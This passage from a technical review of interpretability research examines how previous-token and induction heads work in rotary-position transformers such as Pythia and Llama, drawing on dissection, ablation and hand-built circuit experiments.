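Enouen and Galhotra also examined a matched set of models with 665 million parameters. In the model with RoPE in every layer, a probe identified an item's place among the 20 with 95% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 83% in a model that used RoPE only in layers with a 128-token attention window and no position encoding in the others. On the box task, the share of answers that followed place in the list also fell, from 18% to 10%. A third model combined the same attention windows with RoPE in every layer. Its probe accuracy was slightly lower than the first model's,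 at 92%, but its answers followed place in the list slightly more often, at 19%.

The replacement experiments are causal evidence that the model uses something like a pointer. It works out a place from the question and retrieves the answer marked with the same place. But the place is an item's position in a list, not a token's position in the text, and the model could obtain it by counting separators or repeated words. An induction head that used a pointer would have to find one token among hundreds or thousands and then move exactly one token forward.

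Song and Zhong looked at induction more directly by splitting attention scores into contributions from position and content. In the heads they examined, position explained attention to neighboring tokens, while content explained attention to the token that followed an earlier match. This result favors K-composition, but their formula contains no rotation, so it doesn't directly describe a rotary head.

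None of these experiments changed a rotary model's position signal and then measured an induction head's attention. Ruscio and colleagues say they did not connect the leakage to a fully characterized downstream effect, and Dong and colleagues measured perplexity, which can rise for many reasons. A direct test would remove the positional vectors from an induction head's queries and keys on repeated random tokens and check whether its prefix-matching score falls. For now, the token's identity is the better-supported candidate for what the previous-token head passes on, because it is easy to recover and sufficient for the match, while the position signal is weak after the first 25 tokens, where most induction has to take place.

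## A rotary induction circuit taken apart and rebuilt by hand

In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) traced the induction circuit of a small trained model part by part, then wrote their own version into a model with random weights. Their version passes on only the identity of the preceding token, so it should work if an induction head needs nothing else.

The model follows the Llama design and has 127 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads. Each head has 64 coordinates, and RoPE rotates all of them with a base of 10,000, so the 32 rotary pairs turn at the same speeds as in the earlier worked examples. Unlike Pythia, the model has no unrotated coordinates for matching tokens. Fittschen and colleagues group the pairs by speed into 8 fast, 12 middle and 12 slow pairs.

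They came to the circuit while studying pre-pretraining, a short phase of training on one corpus before the main training on another. They trained a model, the donor, on 100 million words of English web text, then replaced its token embeddings, output matrix and tokenizer and trained it on different English text. The donor still learned much faster than a model that started from random weights, so something useful must have remained in its attention and MLP layers.

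To find the relevant heads, they ran the model on 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once. They measured every head's prefix-matching score and its mean attention to the current and previous tokens. Chance is about 0.008.

### Layer 0 copies the token and adds a constant

Three heads in layer 0 (L0H4, L0H7 and L0H8) attend mainly to the current token, with mean attention of 1.00, 0.66 and 0.59. Copying a token's embedding back to its own position is useful in this model, although it looks pointless and Barbero and colleagues suspected that a similar head in Gemma 7B was a training bug. The copy's norm is about 32 times that of the original embedding, so the copy makes up 97% of the input to the layer's MLP. Copying also compresses the embedding from 63 effective dimensions to 25, so later heads have a smaller subspace to read from.

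The MLP in layer 0 (MLP0) supplies the constant direction that a previous-token head needs. The table shows what happened when Fittschen and colleagues changed parts of layer 0 in the donor. For comparison, a uniform guess over the model's roughly 16,000 tokens would give a copying loss of about 9.7.

| Change to layer 0 | L1H8, attention to previous token | L5H8, prefix-matching score | Copying loss |
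|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.70 | 6.2 |
| MLP0 output set to zero | 0.03 | 0.03 | 11.5 |
| MLP0 output replaced by its mean | 1.00 | 0.80 | 7.8 |
| Attention output set to zero | 1.00 | 0.22 | 11.6 |

The mean output is the same vector at every position, so it carries no information about any particular token or position. The previous-token head L1H8 still works well with it. The head also keeps its full score without layer 0's attention, the other place where an early position signal could arise. The induction head L5H8 needs that attention, presumably because its query depends on the copied token.

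MLP0 has 2,688 neurons, and no single one produces the constant. Each neuron has a gate vector g, an up vector u and a down vector d. For an input x, it adds

SiLU(g · x) (u · x) d

to the residual stream, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). This function equals z/2 plus a part that has the same value for z and −z. If x and −x are equally common as inputs, the second part averages out, and the neuron's mean activation is half the average of (g · x)(u · x). That average tends to be positive when g and u point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite directions.

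Both cases are equally common in the donor, but the neurons don't cancel each other, because each down vector also leans along one shared direction, in proportion to the agreement between g and u. A neuron with a negative mean has a down vector that leans away from this direction, so the two minus signs cancel and the neuron still pushes toward it. 2,080 neurons push the same way, and the rest offset only 2% of the result.

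The constant is 0.38 times as long as MLP0's output. It takes 132 neurons to produce half of it and 649 to produce 90%. Donors with two other random seeds, and donors trained on German, Turkish or sequences of part-of-speech tags, show the same pattern, with relative lengths of 0.41 to 0.59. The relative length is already 0.19 in a randomly initialized MLP0, so training strengthens a constant that is present from the start.

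In larger models, Cheng and colleagues traced the source of constant queries and keys only for layer-0 heads, which can't read MLP0's output. All later heads can read it, so MLP0 is a plausible source of the constant queries and keys in those models' deeper previous-token heads.

### Fast pairs locate the previous token and slow pairs cancel the rest

The donor has two main previous-token heads, L1H8 and L4H9. On random tokens, they put 99% and 96% of their attention on the previous token. Their queries and keys are 97 to 98% constant across tokens, and MLP0's constant direction accounts for 93 to 94% of them. Each head's score is therefore close to the sum of cosines derived earlier. The phases of the fast pairs make this sum peak at offset 1. Zeroing those pairs lowers L1H8's attention to the previous token from 99% to 8%.

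Only 27% of the key's squared length is on the fast pairs, while 55% is on the slow ones. At nearby offsets, the slow pairs add nearly the same negative amount to every score, which should not affect the softmax. Yet zeroing the slow pairs lowers L1H8's attention to the previous token to 0.75.

This happens because the constant direction varies in strength from token to token. A token with a stronger constant gets a longer key, which scales its whole score. The table uses the eight fast pairs from the earlier example, each with amplitude 1, and slow pairs that subtract 6.93, the fast pairs' total at offset 2.

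| Offset | Fast pairs only | Fast pairs only, key 30% longer | Fast and slow pairs | Fast and slow pairs, key 30% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.93 | 9.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 10.40 | 1.07 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 6.93 | 9.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 4.35 | 5.65 | −2.58 | −3.35 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 2.20 | −5.24 | −6.81 |

Suppose the token two positions back has a key 30% longer than the previous token's. With fast pairs alone, it scores 9.01, more than the previous token's 8.00. Larger amplitudes, which normally sharpen the head's attention, would make this error worse. With the slow pairs included, the token two back scores 0 and the previous token scores 1.07. Lengthening a key can't make a zero or negative score positive, so the previous token scores highest whatever the keys' lengths.

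This role for slow pairs can be reconciled with Cheng and colleagues' finding that low frequencies contribute little to attention at a fixed offset. Cheng and colleagues stopped the slow pairs from rotating, which leaves a nearly constant contribution almost unchanged, whereas Fittschen and colleagues set the pairs to zero, which removes the contribution altogether.

The slow pair that Jonasson found in Phi-1 may do the same job. He explained it by its effect on distant tokens, but his calculation uses the average query and key, which hides how key length varies from token to token. If those lengths vary in Phi-1 too, the pair may also help the head at short range.

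*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives independent evidence for constant queries and keys in another small rotary model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. The paper splits the model's weight matrices into rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. In layer 1, one query piece matters on 96.7% of tokens and one key piece on 99.8%. Their interaction is strongest at small offsets and becomes weak or negative farther back, much like the totals in the table.

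Removing that query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head of the layer that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query pieces made no noticeable difference. Several heads in this model therefore share the previous-token computation. The strongest of them gives the previous token only about 60% of its attention, and its constant query also interacts with a key piece for punctuation and similar boundary tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues did not trace the constant query back to an MLP, so their result is evidence for the constant queries and keys but not for where they come from.

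### The induction heads match on slow pairs

In the donor's four induction heads (L4H2, L5H8, L7H1 and L8H6), the 12 slow pairs carry 84 to 88% of the squared length of the queries and keys, and the fast pairs carry only 2 to 3%. An even spread would give 37.5% and 25%. The heads therefore match tokens mainly on the pairs where rotation disturbs the match least, as the mathematics predicts and as Bento's weight measurements suggested for larger models.

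L5H8's key comes mostly through two previous-token heads, L1H8 (53%) and L4H9 (35%). Its query comes mostly from layer 0, with 51% through MLP0 and 18% through L0H4. Zeroing the output of both previous-token heads drops L5H8's prefix-matching score from 0.70 to 0.01, roughly chance.

Zeroing the two heads tests K-composition causally, which studies of attention patterns alone can't do, and it does so in a model that rotates every coordinate. The drop alone doesn't prove that the keys are responsible, because zeroing the heads can also disturb later layers in other ways. The keys are still the most likely explanation, because the measured routes show that the two heads supply most of the key.

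### Writing the circuit into random weights

Fittschen and colleagues next wrote the circuit into a randomly initialized model, with each part in the same head or layer as in the donor. They took statistics such as lengths and angles from the donor but copied none of its weights. They added the structure to the random weights and kept the overall scale of an ordinary initialization, so that the model would differ from a random one in structure but not in weight size.

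The circuit carries token identity in "codes", which are fixed 64-dimensional subspaces of the residual stream. One code holds the current token and another the previous token, so a later head can read either one separately.

1. **Current-token heads.** The query and key matrices of three layer-0 heads are random, but their corresponding rows have a cosine of 0.71. A token's query therefore resembles its own key, and the head finds the current token by content. If the same token also occurs earlier, attending to that copy does no harm, because both have the same embedding. The heads write the token's identity into the current-token code.
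2. **The constant.** In MLP0, the construction turns 40% of the squared length of each gate and up vector toward the current-token code. Within that code, it sets each neuron's gate–up cosine at random, with the same spread as in the donor. It then tilts the neuron's down vector along one fixed direction in proportion to the cosine.
3. **Previous-token heads.** L1H8 and L4H9 form both queries and keys from the constant direction. On each fast pair, the key leads the query by one token's rotation, so all the cosines reach their maximum at offset 1. On the slow pairs, the query and key have opposite signs, which puts them half a turn apart and makes their contribution negative. The amplitudes make this contribution cancel the fast pairs' total at offset 2, as in the table above. The middle pairs have random amplitudes and phases. The heads write the token they attend to into the previous-token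 code.
4. **Induction heads.** The query reads the current-token code and the key reads the previous-token code, on the slow pairs only. The 12 slow pairs have 24 coordinates, and the heads fill them from the 24 directions of each code that carry the least squared length. This choice leaves out a large component that all tokens share and that would make every key look like a match. The value reads the current-token code, and the output goes into a third code.

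The table compares the two circuits on random tokens. The hand-built values are from before any training.

| Measurement | Donor | Hand-built |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to current token: L0H4, L0H7, L0H8 | 1.00, 0.66, 0.59 | 0.81, 0.45, 0.46 |
| Length of the constant relative to MLP0's output | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Attention to previous token: L1H8, L4H9 | 0.99, 0.96 | 0.97, 0.99 |
| Attention to previous token without slow pairs | 0.75 | 0.68 |
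| Prefix-matching score | 0.70 (L5H8) | 0.74 to 0.81 (all four heads) |

The untrained induction scores are the clearest evidence that the mechanism works as described. The hand-built tag contains no absolute position, so an induction head under RoPE can find the right token from the previous token's identity alone. However, the scores measure only where the heads attend. The output matrix is still random, so the model has to learn in training how to turn the third code into a prediction.

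Larger models may also pass the tag through a limited subspace. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) describes a "bridge subspace" that connects the output of previous-token heads to the QK circuits of induction heads. It has 50 dimensions in GPT-2 and one twentieth as many dimensions as the residual stream in the other language models tested. Removing this subspace from the attention calculation greatly reduced accuracy, but keeping only this subspace reduced it only slightly. The subspace resembles the previous-token code, although it serves many heads at once.

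### How much of the pretraining advantage the circuit explains

Fittschen and colleagues tested whether the circuit is what helps the donor learn, since good attention scores don't show this. Before the main training, they either copied parts of the donor into an otherwise random model or replaced the same parts of the full donor with fresh random weights. The table gives the share of the donor's perplexity advantage that each model had after 30 million words of training.

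| Parts | Copied into a random model | Replaced in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 14% | 30% |
| Layer 0 and the 2 previous-token heads | 64% | 28% |
| Layer 0 and the 4 induction heads | 39% | 14% |
| Layer 0 and all 6 circuit heads | 79% | 6% |
| Layer 0 and 6 random heads | 37% | 28% |
| The 6 circuit heads without layer 0 | 15% | 59% |
| 6 random heads without layer 0 | −12% | 97% |

Copying layer 0 and the six circuit heads recovers 79% of the advantage, compared with 37% for layer 0 and six random heads from the same layers. The copied parts contain about 9.7 million parameters, or 7.7% of the model, and most of the rest of the donor seems to contribute little. When the copied parts are replaced in the donor, it keeps 6% of its advantage.

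The induction heads add almost nothing without their previous-token heads. Layer 0 and the four induction heads reach 39%, about the same as layer 0 and six random heads, while layer 0 and the two previous-token heads reach 64%. A model that starts with the tags in place apparently learns to use them quickly, but induction heads have little information to use until the tags exist. The circuit heads also do poorly without layer 0, which supplies the constant direction and the token copy.

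The hand-built circuit did better than the copied one. After 30 million words, the median perplexity over three runs was 70.5 with the hand-built circuit, 70.9 with the full donor and 88.4 with random weights. The first two are effectively tied because their ranges overlap, from 70.1 to 71.3 with the hand-built circuit and from 70.7 to 71.6 with the full donor. Because the hand-built model contains no donor weights, its gain can't come from knowledge of English stored in those weights. It may do better than the copied circuit because the donor's heads had adapted to token embeddings that the reset removed.

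Training also keeps the donor's circuit in place. When Fittschen and colleagues trained the same donor with three different seeds, the induction scores of its 144 heads correlated at 0.97 between runs, and the induction heads shared by all three runs were the donor's original ones. Three runs from the same random layers had a correlation of 0.01 and no induction head in common.

### Where the advantage ends

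The donor's advantage is temporary. After 10 million words of the main training, the best English donor's perplexity is 45% lower than that of a model that started from random weights. For the 100-million-word donor, the difference is about 21% after 30 million words, 3% after 100 million and 1% after 300 million, which is within the variation between runs. Models that start from random weights form their own induction heads between about 15 and 30 million words, and the donor then loses most of its advantage. Fittschen and colleagues tested the hand-built circuit only at 30 million words, near the point where it should help a lot, and the figures for longer training come from the full donor.

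By 300 million words, the best starting point was a donor trained on Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of matching brackets. It led to a perplexity of 32.2, compared with 32.9 for the English donor and 33.2 for random weights. The Shuffle-Dyck donor has no induction heads, so they can't explain its smaller but longer-lasting advantage.

The size of the advantage may also depend on how the comparison model's random weights were initialized. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced a 5.4% perplexity improvement from pre-pretraining on simulated cellular automata. When they drew the initial token embeddings from a much narrower distribution, both models improved, but the one without pre-pretraining improved enough to close the gap. They didn't test a copied induction circuit, and Fittschen and colleagues tuned their learning rates for the model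 with random weights. Still, a better initialization could reduce the gap between 88.4 and 70.9, which would also change the percentages in the table.

The dissection covers only one small English donor. Larger models, or models trained for longer, may divide these functions differently among their heads. The random-token test also places the match only 127 tokens back, where the slow pairs are still almost fully aligned. By 1,000 tokens, as in the earlier base-10,000 example, a match on these pairs would lose more than half its strength. The slow pairs in the hand-built previous-token heads lose their cancelling effect over the same distance. The results therefore establish K-composition under full rotation only at short range.

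The circuit also matches only one preceding token. If "b" has occurred several times with different tokens after it, a head that compares two or three preceding tokens can often select the right occurrence to continue. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) built such heads into language models with about 340 million parameters, which reduced a transformer's perplexity by 6.7%. In GLA, a linear-attention model, heads that matched sequences of several lengths reduced perplexity four times as much as heads that matched a single token.

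## Removing the directional part of the rotation in Pythia and Llama

The hand-built circuit shows that rotary phases are enough to make a previous-token head in a small model. To test whether larger trained models depend on these phases, Li deleted part of the rotary score from one head at a time in Pythia-410m, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B. In each model, the deletion that harmed induction most was in one of the two strongest previous-token heads.

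### The cosine part and the sine part

Take one rotary pair, with query (q₁, q₂) and key (k₁, k₂) before rotation. At offset r, the pair adds

(q₁k₁ + q₂k₂) cos(rθ) + (q₁k₂ − q₂k₁) sin(rθ)

to the score, a form that *Full Attention Strikes Back* also uses. The coefficient of the cosine is the ordinary dot product. The coefficient of the sine is zero when the query and key are parallel, and its sign depends on which way the key is turned from the query. Because cos(rθ) is the same at r and −r, the cosine part treats the token one back and the token one ahead alike. The sine part changes sign, so it raises one of them and lowers the other by the same amount.

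The sine part matters because it moves the peak of the score away from the current token. A language model doesn't need it to distinguish the previous token from the next one, because the causal mask already hides the next token. The table splits the score of the earlier example head into its cosine and sine parts. That head has 32 pairs of amplitude 1, and its keys are rotated forward by one extra position.

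| Offset | Cosine part | Sine part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (next token, masked) | 30.15 | −1.85 | 28.30 |
| 0 (current token) | 30.92 | 0.00 | 30.92 |
| 1 (previous token) | 30.15 | 1.85 | 32.00 |

Without the sine part, the current token gets the most attention, by about 2,000 to 1 if every amplitude is 10. The eight fastest pairs contribute 1.83 of the 1.85 at offset 1, because the slower pairs turn through very small angles, whose sines are close to zero.

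Deleting the sine part should harm a head that matches content much less than one that attends by position. In the simplest induction head, a matching tag gives a key parallel to the query, so there is no sine part to delete. Pythia's unrotated coordinates also have no sine part. The deletion is therefore a fairly selective test of attention by position, although it would also weaken an induction head whose phases make its match peak at some distance.

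### Previous-token heads in seven models

Li first looked for signs of this directional computation in the weights. The matrix M = W_Qᵀ W_K compares a query with a key at offset 0. In *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025), Saponati, Sager and colleagues split such matrices into a symmetric part, whose score stays the same when two tokens swap places, and an antisymmetric part, whose score changes sign. They found that bidirectional training makes the matrices more symmetric, while training on next-token prediction makes them directional.

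Even so, the symmetric part is usually larger. *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention* (Jamil and Kapadia, 2026) applied the same split to the attention scores of 1,776 heads in five models. The antisymmetric part was larger in only 17 of Pythia-410m's 384 heads.

Li adds a measure based on the eigenvalues λ of M:

D = Σ |Im λ| / Σ |λ|.

A matrix with real eigenvalues stretches or flips vectors along fixed directions, while one with complex eigenvalues also rotates them. D is the share of the eigenvalues' total size that comes from their imaginary parts, so a high D indicates rotation. Li ranked all the heads in each model by D and checked where the five strongest previous-token heads ranked. A percentile of 0.89 in the table means a head has a higher D than 89% of the heads in its model.

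| Model | Position scheme | Head size | Median percentile of the five heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | RoPE on 25% of coordinates | 64 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on 25% of coordinates | 128 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE on all coordinates | 128 | 0.79 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 96 | 0.26 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned absolute | 64 | 0.23 |
| GPT-2 small | Learned absolute | 64 | 0.21 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned absolute | 128 | 0.14 |

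All three rotary models rank above all four other models. This also holds for the top one, three or ten heads, and when any one model is left out. Head size doesn't explain the gap, because Pythia-410m, a rotary model, has 64 coordinates per head, the same as GPT-2 and OPT.

Only one of the 35 ways to choose the top three of seven models selects the three rotary models, so the exact p-value is 1/35, or 0.029. This is the smallest value the test can give with seven models. The test also treats the models as independent, although the two Pythia models are closely related. Only one model uses ALiBi and only one rotates every coordinate, and Li names both as limitations.

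Li first correlated D with previous-token attention over all heads, after accounting for the size of the antisymmetric part. The correlation was positive in every rotary model, but also in OPT (0.35), BLOOM (0.34) and GPT-Neo (0.20). Only GPT-2 had a negative correlation (−0.21), and its confidence interval included zero. Li argues that the many heads with almost no previous-token attention distort this correlation, and that the strongest heads are the right ones to compare. This is reasonable, but Li seems to have made the argument after seeing the mixed result, which makes the p-value less convincing.

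"Rotational" is also a relative description. The previous-token heads in the rotary models have a D near that of a random matrix of the same kind, about 0.61, while the median head in those models has a D of 0.40 to 0.45. The previous-token heads stand out because they keep roughly the rotation that random weights start with, while most other heads lose much of theirs.

Li's explanation for the other four models is that their previous-token heads don't need rotation in M. In models with learned position vectors, such as GPT-2, a head can match the vectors of neighboring positions. This comparison is symmetric, and the causal mask rules out the later neighbor. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which adds position information directly to the attention score, so its queries and keys don't need to contain any.

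Induction heads in GPT-2 look symmetric too. Li predicted the opposite and reports that the prediction failed. A symmetric M makes sense for a head that compares the current token with a copy of the same token. It is also consistent with Bento's finding that rotation has little effect on the weights of induction heads in four other rotary models.

### Does the signature come from rotation?

D doesn't measure the sine part directly. M is the comparison at offset 0, where every sine is zero, so it contains only the cosine coefficients. A head could have a perfectly symmetric M and still use its sine part to attend to the previous token. The link between the signature and the rotation therefore has to be established empirically.

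Li calculated the share of each head's rotary weight that belongs to the sine part. Heads with a larger share tend to attend more to the previous token, with correlations of 0.53 in Pythia-410m, 0.42 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.50 in Llama. In Llama, heads also tend to attend more to the previous token when more of their directional weight is in fast pairs, as expected if those pairs set the offset.

Li then recalculated the extra correlation between D and previous-token attention, this time also accounting for the amount of sine weight and the speeds of the pairs that hold it. It fell from 0.35 to 0.14 in Pythia-410m, from 0.50 to 0.31 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.33 to almost nothing in Llama. A purely rank-based calculation gave smaller reductions of 47%, 10% and 70%. All these quantities come from the same weights, so the overlap doesn't show that the sine part causes the signature.

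Li used two placebo controls to test whether any similar calculation would have done as well. In the first, Li divided the coordinates of GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo into rotary pairs, as though these models used RoPE. The resulting "sine share" did not correlate significantly with previous-token attention, and accounting for it reduced D's correlation by only 4 to 22%.

The other control kept Pythia's rotated coordinates but shuffled which ones formed a pair and how fast each pair rotated. The shuffled versions reduced the correlation by 31 to 38% on average. The true pairing reduced it more than the shuffles did in Pythia-410m (p = 0.039), but not clearly so in Pythia-1.4B (p = 0.12). Much of the effect therefore comes from how heavily a head uses its rotated coordinates, and the evidence that the exact phases matter is weak.

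### Deleting the sine part from one head

In a more direct ablation, Li set one head's sine coefficients to zero, left its cosine part and every other head unchanged, and measured the loss on an induction task. The table shows the head with the largest effect in each model. The probabilities are the geometric averages corresponding to the losses.

| Model | Head | Rank by previous-token attention | Induction loss | Probability of the correct token |
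|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | L5H2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 → 2.24 | 59% → 11% |
| Pythia-1.4B | L1H11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 → 1.11 | 57% → 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | L14H26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 → 0.91 | 74% → 40% |

Li estimates that if the most damaging head were a random one, the probability of it ranking this high in all three models would be about one in 100 million. In plots of L5H2's attention scores, the peak at the previous token flattens, as expected from the cosine-only example.

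The Llama result is the most useful because the model has no unrotated coordinates. Cheng and colleagues had listed L14H26 among the strongest previous-token heads in the instruction-tuned version of the model, but they couldn't tell from its attention alone whether any later head used it. The ablation shows that Llama's induction depends on this head.

The claim in the abstract that the deletion "eliminates induction" is too strong. Guessing at random among 50 candidate tokens would give a loss of 3.9, well above the 2.24 of the worst case. Llama still gives the correct token an average probability of about 40%. Either other heads must still perform part of the circuit's function, or the damaged head must still attend to the previous token some of the time.

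In 92% to 99% of heads, depending on the model, removing the directional part changes the induction loss by less than 0.01. These include the other heads that give the previous token more than half their attention, probably because several heads do the same job and the rest compensate when one is disrupted. Removing it from a few heads that give the previous token little attention raises the loss by up to 0.17, so these heads may take part in the circuit in some other way.

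Llama's strongest previous-token head, in layer 0, is not the critical one. Li suggests that it comes too early to supply the induction heads. This explanation is unsatisfying because K-composition only requires the previous-token head to be in an earlier layer than the induction head. The previous-token head in the original two-layer models was in the first layer, and the critical head in Pythia-1.4B is in the second layer. Llama's layer-0 head may have a backup elsewhere, or it may write its output where the induction heads don't read.

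The placebo controls apply only to the weight signature. Li reports no matching control for the ablation, such as removing an equally large piece of the same head's cosine part. The sweep over all heads partly makes up for this by showing that deleting the sine part is harmless in almost every head, but it doesn't show that L5H2 is more sensitive to losing its sine part than to other damage of the same size.

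GPT-2 has no sine part to delete, so Li removed the antisymmetric part of M instead. For L4H11, the sharp previous-token head in layer 4, this raised induction loss by about 50%, compared with a fourfold rise for L5H2 in Pythia-410m. The effect was larger for the induction head L5H1, where the loss rose from 0.21 to 1.77. For two other induction heads, L5H5 and L6H9, the loss hardly changed. None of the weight measures, including D, predicted which heads the removal would affect.

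Deleting the sine part from a trained model also shows only how much that model relies on it, not whether a rotary model must use it. In Li's experiments, small models trained without the sine part still learned induction.

### From the previous-token head to the induction head

If L5H2 supplies the tags for induction, later induction heads should read its output through their keys. Li tested this by ranking every earlier head by its K-composition score with each induction head.

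| Model | Induction head | Highest-ranked earlier head | Number of earlier heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | L5H1 | L4H11 | 60 |
| GPT-2 small | L5H5 | L4H11 | 60 |
| GPT-2 small | L6H9 | L4H11 | 72 |
| Pythia-410m | L8H6 | L5H2 | 128 |
| Pythia-410m | L10H9 | L5H2 | 160 |
| Pythia-410m | L11H14 | L5H2 | 176 |

The known previous-token head ranks first every time. In Pythia-410m, deleting it also does the most damage, so two quite different methods identify the same head. However, the score is ambiguous because it ignores rotation, and Li gives no ranking for Llama, where this would matter more. Li also doesn't report how L5H2 ranks for later heads unrelated to induction. If it ranked first for those too, the result would mean much less.

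An independent search supports the choice of heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) searched for heads by their attention patterns and found that L5H2 is by far the most selective previous-token head in Pythia-410m. L8H6 and L11H14 were among the heads selective for induction.

Xu also removed whole groups of previous-token heads from three larger models, which avoids the problem of one head compensating for the loss of another. The models had to complete a single pair of random tokens that had appeared once earlier in a 256-token sequence. Even the intact models rarely got it right.

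| Model | Previous-token heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

K-composition predicts the drop to zero or nearly zero, but the controls are weak. In OLMoE, removing random heads already caused most of the loss. Xu lists the same three control figures for a separate test that removed only three or four induction heads, so the random heads may not match the previous-token heads in number or layer. Accuracy can also vary widely with the choice of random heads. In another test on Pythia 1B, it ranged from 0.65% to 36% across nine random sets.

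Neither study shows that the damage passes through the induction heads' attention. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested this in a very small rotary model with two attention layers. Each sequence showed two labeled images and then repeated one of them, and the model had to give the repeated image's label. Guessing between the two labels would be right half the time.

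They removed the output of all three previous-token heads in two ways. When they kept the second layer's attention as it was in the intact model, accuracy stayed at 99.85%. When they let the attention change but held the second layer's values fixed, accuracy fell to 69.87%. The previous-token heads therefore affect accuracy almost entirely by changing where the later heads attend rather than what those heads copy.

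In the same model, removing one previous-token head at a time made only one of the three look important, but when Singh and colleagues left just one of them active, each could support at least one induction head. Similar redundancy may explain the near-zero effects in Li's sweep. Composition scores identified the main connection in the small model, but Singh and colleagues found them "way noisier" than the ablations.

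Li did not run path patching on the large models and leaves it to future work. This method replaces only the signal that one head sends to another and keeps every other route unchanged. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) showed that it is feasible at this scale by using it in Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B on a related task, in which the model sees sums whose answers are all one too high and has to continue the pattern. In Llama, the paper identified five previous-token heads in layers 21 to 24 and three heads in layers 23 and 26 that carry out the induction-like step. L14H26 is not among them, but this doesn't contradict the ablation because the task is different. No one has yet traced the route from L14H26 to a particular induction head.

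## Searches for induction heads in Pythia, Llama and other rotary models

Most searches for induction heads in rotary models did not examine the role of rotation. Researchers ran a model on repeated random tokens, scored each head by where it attended, removed the highest-scoring heads and measured the effect on the model's performance. They found induction heads in Pythia, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and InternLM2 models, but few checked whether previous-token heads supply the induction heads' keys.

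### High scores in small models

The broadest survey is Neel Nanda's *Induction Mosaic*, a set of heatmaps covering about 40 open models. Each cell shows one head's prefix-matching score. The survey has no ablations, so it shows how common the attention pattern is but not whether the models use it.

In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) scored and ablated heads in eight small models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT families. The best head in each model scored between 0.869 (Pythia-70m) and 0.978 (Pythia-160m), compared with about 0.011 by chance. Saldaña Ulloa then set that head's output to zero and compared the loss of copying ability with the loss from zeroing each of 24 random heads. The top head's effect was 4.3 standard deviations above the random average in Pythia-160m and 2.1 in Pythia-410m. It was largest (9.6) in OPT-125m, which uses learned position vectors, and weak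 in the GPT-2 models.

In Pythia-70m, removing the top head lowered the copying measure by 1.41, but removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. An MLP can't move information between positions, so it can't be doing the matching. Removing almost any important component can therefore reduce copying, so a large drop alone is weak evidence for a specific circuit. Pythia-160m offers better evidence of specificity, because removing its top head left the model's preference for real words over impossible letter strings almost unchanged. Saldaña Ulloa tested only the induction head, not the previous-token head.

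### Induction heads and few-shot learning

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested whether induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B help with few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. In Llama, about 3% of heads had a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3, and some reached 0.98.

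In one task, the model labels a sequence of four letters "Foo" if it repeats two letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" otherwise. Given ten examples, Llama got 91.3% right. When Crosbie and Shutova replaced the outputs of the top 1% of heads, about ten heads, with their average outputs, accuracy fell to 59.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When they did the same to random heads in the same layers, accuracy was 85.9%.

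They also tried a narrower intervention that kept the heads but blocked each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. The table gives Llama's accuracy after ten examples, with each intervention applied to 3% of the heads.

| Task | Intact model | Induction heads removed | Only the induction pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
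| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5% | 52.9% | 58.9% | 84.6% |
| Center-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4% | 50.7% | 52.3% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs (fruit, then animal) | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |

Blocking the induction attention pattern does 57 to 95% as much damage as removing the heads. These heads therefore help mostly by attending where an induction head should. The test doesn't show how the heads find the right position, and Crosbie and Shutova note that they identify induction heads by behavior, without verifying the mechanism.

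In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) came to a different conclusion about few-shot learning. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task. To find function-vector heads, they gave the model examples with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average from correct examples of the same task, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. Their 12 models were seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B.

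In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15%. The two scores are still correlated, since function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the top induction heads may therefore remove some of the function-vector mechanism too.

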